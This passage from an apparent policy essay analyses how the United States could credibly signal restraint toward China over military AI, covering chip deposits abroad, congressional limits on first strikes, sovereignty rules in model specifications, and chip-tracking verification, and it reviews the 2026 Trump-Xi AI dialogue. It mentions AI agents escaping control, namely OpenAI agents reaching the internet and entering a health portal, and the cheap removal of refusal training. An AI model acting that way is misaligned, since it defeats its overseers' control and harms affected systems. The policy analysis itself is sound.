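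The testing centre might be useful to inspectors, but spending money on it would prove very little about American intentions. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units in a war with China, and that dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that China will attack early unless the United States pays for some visible sign of good intentions. A restrained government will pay up to 20 units to avoid the war. An aggressive government will pay up to 120, because paying avoids the loss of 20 and lets it gain 100 later. Any amount too high for the aggressive government is also too high for the restrained one, so seeing the United States pay doesn't help China tell which kind of government it faces.

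Instalments don't help, because an aggressive government owes the same amounts whether it attacks or not. It can keep paying until its AI is ready.

A penalty of more than 100 units that falls only on a promise-breaker would make even the aggressive government keep its promise. China could then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. Tying hands can therefore cope with type shift, as long as the penalty also exceeds what the next government would gain by breaking the promise. Power shift is harder to handle because that gain could outgrow the penalty.

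A reducible cost creates a similar incentive by putting the government's property at risk instead of its reputation. The government pays first, as a tenant pays a deposit, and recovers the payment if it keeps its promise. This doesn't depend on American voters caring about a broken promise to China, or on allies being strong enough to punish one. But the deposit has to be worth more to the government than an attack would be.

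### What a president and Congress could do now

A president could start by appointing people whose careers show respect for limits on force, particularly to the Pentagon posts that oversee secret weapons. Chinese officials could study the nominees' speeches and records. But a president can replace these people quickly. Even a lifelong sceptic of war has never served a government that could win one with almost no losses, so past records don't show how these officials would act in such a government. Appointments therefore do little against either type shift or power shift, though China could take the sudden removal of cautious officials as a warning.

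Rules on how the government uses AI would create more obstacles. Patell and Guest suggest that the government publish the limits on its AI systems, audit any removal of those limits, let as few people as possible use versions without them, and change them only through a public process. If the Pentagon wanted a model that would help plan an attack on China's nuclear forces, someone would have to request the change and an auditor would record it. A determined president could easily overcome these obstacles, so they would do little about the power shift problem. They would slow a new president who wanted to reverse his predecessor's policy, unless he could rewrite the rules by issuing his own order.

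The Pentagon could also stop waiving its usual reports to Congress on secret weapons that AI helped to develop, or Congress could outlaw such waivers. Patell and Guest also propose that the Pentagon declare it would use these weapons only in response to aggression, and that its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee secret programmes, join talks with foreign governments. China could check that the new rules existed but could not see the reports. It might also read the rules as a sign that the United States was close to having such weapons, and speed up its own work. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

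The strongest of these measures would be a law requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, including one that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. For covert action, Congress could replace the vague duty to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed number of days. It could abolish the exception that lets presidents keep the full intelligence committees uninformed after 180 days. It could also require the president to notify the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert operation amounts to a use of force.

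The more members of Congress a president tells about a planned first strike, the more likely it is that one will object in public. Suppose each member told had a 2% chance of objecting, whatever the others did. The chance of at least one objection would be about 15% if the president told eight members and about 87% if he told 100. Presidents of both parties will resist wider notice because members could also leak operations that most Americans would support.

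Such a law would bind the next president as well as the current one, so it would address type shift better than appointments or internal rules can. A president could declare a policy against first strikes by memorandum, but his successor could cancel it the same way. Power shift would remain a problem even with a law, because the law depends on officials obeying it and voters caring about it. Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough, but they think several together might reassure a rival that already had doubts about a decisive advantage. For such a rival, a law a president signed against his own interest would be better evidence than a speech.

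### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

The United States has promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in both the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing this principle into American developers' model specifications, which describe how the developers want their AI systems to behave. The aim is for the systems to refuse to help destroy another state.

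Stating this publicly is inexpensive and fairly easy. Developers already publish specifications, and deleting the principle would attract attention. Guaranteeing it is much harder, because anyone who holds a model's internal parameters can undo its refusal training at little expense. China would need to know that the Pentagon is still running the model that developers trained to refuse.

A model could also help an attacker without being asked to attack anyone. Engineers might ask it for a better material, a quieter engine or a faster way to find software flaws, and later use the answers to build a weapon. A model that refused all such work would be much less useful to science and industry.

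If AI systems help build their successors, each one would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same principle. Otherwise a new government could have a more obedient model built, which is the type shift problem again. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that a few years of research could probably make present systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing the same with more capable systems may be extremely difficult.

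The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens the case for American credibility. A government that excludes a supplier because its model refuses certain tasks will find it hard to persuade China that American models would refuse to attack China.

### Chips abroad as a forfeit

The United States could deposit valuable property with a third party and get it back only if it kept its promise. Money would work badly as a deposit because, if the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep them in a country over which it has little control and still use them over the internet for as long as it likes. If it attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy them.

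Chips also have an advantage over money when power shifts, because they become more valuable as AI does more work. In the earlier example, an AI lead raises the gain from an attack from $100 billion to $5,000 billion. If all American AI chips were worth $1,000 billion today and the United States kept 20% of them abroad, it would lose $200 billion by attacking, which is enough to deter it. If the lead also raised the total value of American chips to $20,000 billion, the United States would lose $4,000 billion by attacking. That is less than it would gain, so it would have to keep more than 25% of its chips abroad. It would also have to keep sending new chips as the old ones became obsolete.

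The deposit protects against type shift better than any American law does, because the next president has no authority over the host country. But the host would have to be independent enough to punish Washington and secure enough to protect American models from theft, and few countries are both. It would also have to notice the attack and know who was responsible. A covert operation might leave the host unsure, and if the United States attacked openly, the United States might use its new weapons to take back the chips at the same time.

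Patell and Guest describe two even more speculative ideas. Weapons could have built-in limits that prevent their use in a first strike, or a confirmed American first strike could automatically cut the power to important military data centres. The second idea has a loose precedent in the Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

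The problem with both is deciding what counts as an attack. The United States would have a reason to trick its own weapons into detecting Chinese aggression, and China would have a reason to fake an American strike so that American defences shut down. A simpler limit, such as making a missile disable itself inside Chinese airspace, only requires the missile to detect its own location. Even then, China would need to know that the limit could not be removed and that the United States had no missiles without it.

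### What China would have to verify

Chinese inspectors would have to show that the American AI systems they know about cannot or will not help to threaten China's survival. They would also have to rule out the existence of powerful systems that they don't know about. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), stress how hard it is to verify a negative claim of this sort. Even if an inspection revealed a secret data centre, further inspections could not prove that there were no others.

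Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could start at the factories and follow each chip from there. If the United States had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the missing 200,000 could still be enough for a very powerful system. Existing chips are especially hard to account for because nobody has tracked them from the start.

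| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centres | Possible now, with access to the sites |
| Chips prove their location remotely | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Inspectors repeat part of the declared work | A data centre's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |
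| Limits on data entering and leaving a group of chips | The chips can answer users but can't easily join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Chips are doing the work their owner declared | Needs years of development |
| Protected areas inside chips | Tests examined the same model that people use | Basic versions exist or are close, but a government might break them |
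| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Possible now |

The location check uses the speed of light. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. But if someone steals the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

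Inspectors could also track computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 6.8 million of them, at most 400,000 could have gone into forbidden work. If a forbidden training run needs 20 million chip-hours, one such data centre could not have done it alone, but 60 could have shared it, because their unexplained hours add up to 24 million. Developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small ones too.

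In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) find that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to detect violations. One relies on security features inside chips, two on monitoring devices attached to chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each method missed half of all violations and the methods failed independently, the six together would miss fewer than 2%. But some of the technology has not been built or tested against a serious attacker.

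Progress has been slow. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited a later estimate that the technology might still need several years. China would also have to trust hardware designed by American companies. Its internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected hidden access in one of the company's products, so China would probably insist on examining or building the devices itself.

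These methods are better suited to checking how countries develop AI than how they use it. Inspectors who can account for every chip could tell whether the United States had kept a promise not to train a system above a certain size. They would learn much less about what the Pentagon asked an approved system to do. To check that, they would need to monitor the running model and make sure no copy had been taken out of the facility. An agreement that stopped either country from getting a decisive lead would therefore be easier to verify than a promise not to use one. It would also avoid much of the power shift problem, although the United States would have to give up the lead it wants.

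### When openness creates a new danger

Inspections can threaten the country that accepts them. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, the clearest case, inspectors looking for banned weapons also learned how Saddam Hussein protected himself, and his main enemy, the United States, was helping to run the inspections.

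Disclosing the locations of AI data centres would also give a rival a list of targets. A Chinese inspector with access to a US model's parameters could copy the model, giving China the capability it had come to check. China, for its part, worries that inspections could show exactly how far behind it is and which chip shortages hurt it most.

Suppose China would feel safe only with visits to 80% of large American data centres, while the United States could tolerate visits to no more than half. No level of access would satisfy both, even if both governments were sincere. Better technology could make agreement easier. For example, a protected area inside a chip might let a Chinese tester run approved questions on an American model and see the scores without seeing the parameters. But where such tools aren't ready, inspectors can only compensate with more access, which exposes more sensitive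 information.

Trump seems to have decided against openness. After meeting Xi in September 2026, he said "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, though tests suggest six to nine months. His argument is reasonable if openness means handing over models or methods, but it is weaker against inspections that reveal only where chips are. A president who believes his country is far ahead also has more need to reassure its rival.

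### Safety in parallel

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each government regulates its own companies and officials compare testing methods. This approach avoids most of these problems. If China's leaders changed their minds about cooperation, the United States would lose some useful conversations but would not have given up a weapon or revealed a secret.

In such an exchange, an American official could tell a Chinese laboratory to check for the weakness that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in the Hugging Face attack. This would make the laboratory's tests safer without making its models more capable. Other information is riskier to share. A good test of whether a model can break into power stations may also help someone train a model to do it.

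Parallel safety work is fairly robust to power shift, since a government has more reason to control its AI as the AI becomes more dangerous. It is less robust to type shift, because a new leader may not take the danger seriously. It is also almost no evidence of restraint, since two governments could agree completely on how to stop an AI system from escaping while each prepared to use its own against the other.

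### A joint laboratory

Some proposals would go much further and have countries build advanced AI together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium whose member states would ban all advanced AI development outside it. If the United States and China both belonged and shared the results, neither would gain a lead over the other, so neither would need to promise not to use one.

A joint laboratory meant to get around distrust would need more verification than almost any other plan. Each country would want proof that the other had no secret laboratory, and the host country could seize the joint one. Agreeing on the order of steps would also be a problem. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but it wanted to keep its bombs until controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed.

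A small laboratory that built only testing and inspection tools would be more realistic. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating an explosion's size. Two years later, the two countries' 1974 treaty limiting such tests came into force with new rules for checking compliance. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to defeat one another's chip monitors in a neutral country. They would not have to exchange models, and both governments would learn whether the devices worked before relying on them.

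### From Beijing to Shenzhen

So far the two governments have chosen to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026 that they were discussing AI guardrails. He did not think they would be having these talks if China were ahead, and he wanted to spread American practices and values to the rest of the world, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. His remarks would not have reassured Chinese officials who suspected that safety talks were a way to preserve American dominance.

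| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Bessent says the two governments are discussing guardrails |
| 20–23 September | Trade negotiators meet in New York and Washington and hold a first session on AI |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington; the leaders agree to a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Bessent says he expects the dialogue to cover tests before models are released |
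| 16 November | The United States tightens limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including remote access |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Date set for the next session |

The official texts from September are short and nearly identical, and neither commits either country to restrict anything. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

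China's commerce ministry describes the dialogue as part of the trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders who already meet regularly, but it could end if the trade talks collapse, and the current trade truce expires in January. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

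The agenda has become somewhat clearer. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is close to Sheehan's idea. American officials kept export controls, China's main public complaint, off the agenda in September (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*).

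In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

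Even a written version of the agreement would allow a president to order an AI-enabled first strike, because a human would be involved in the decision. The agreement could reduce the chance that a faulty system starts a war by itself, a goal both countries share, but neither can check whether the other's commanders simply approve whatever the machine recommends.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, and type shift affects personal understandings like this one most.

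### What counts as an incident

The incident channel could be valuable if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital or power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate. The United States might prevent retaliation by promptly telling them that a company had lost control of a test and giving them technical details to help stop the agent. Chinese officials could partly check this account by seeing whether the details helped.

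When the two governments announced the channel, they gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. Bessent said it was for national security incidents, which might exclude the theft of data from an ordinary company. The governments still need to decide who would answer at night and whether a country that reported its own accident would get any protection from sanctions. Without it, officials who feared punishment would have a reason to stay silent.

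The next session was supposed to work out more of the details, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported that it was set for 27 November. Both sides also have to answer the channel in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead of Australia's, the US government might have had nothing to report for months.
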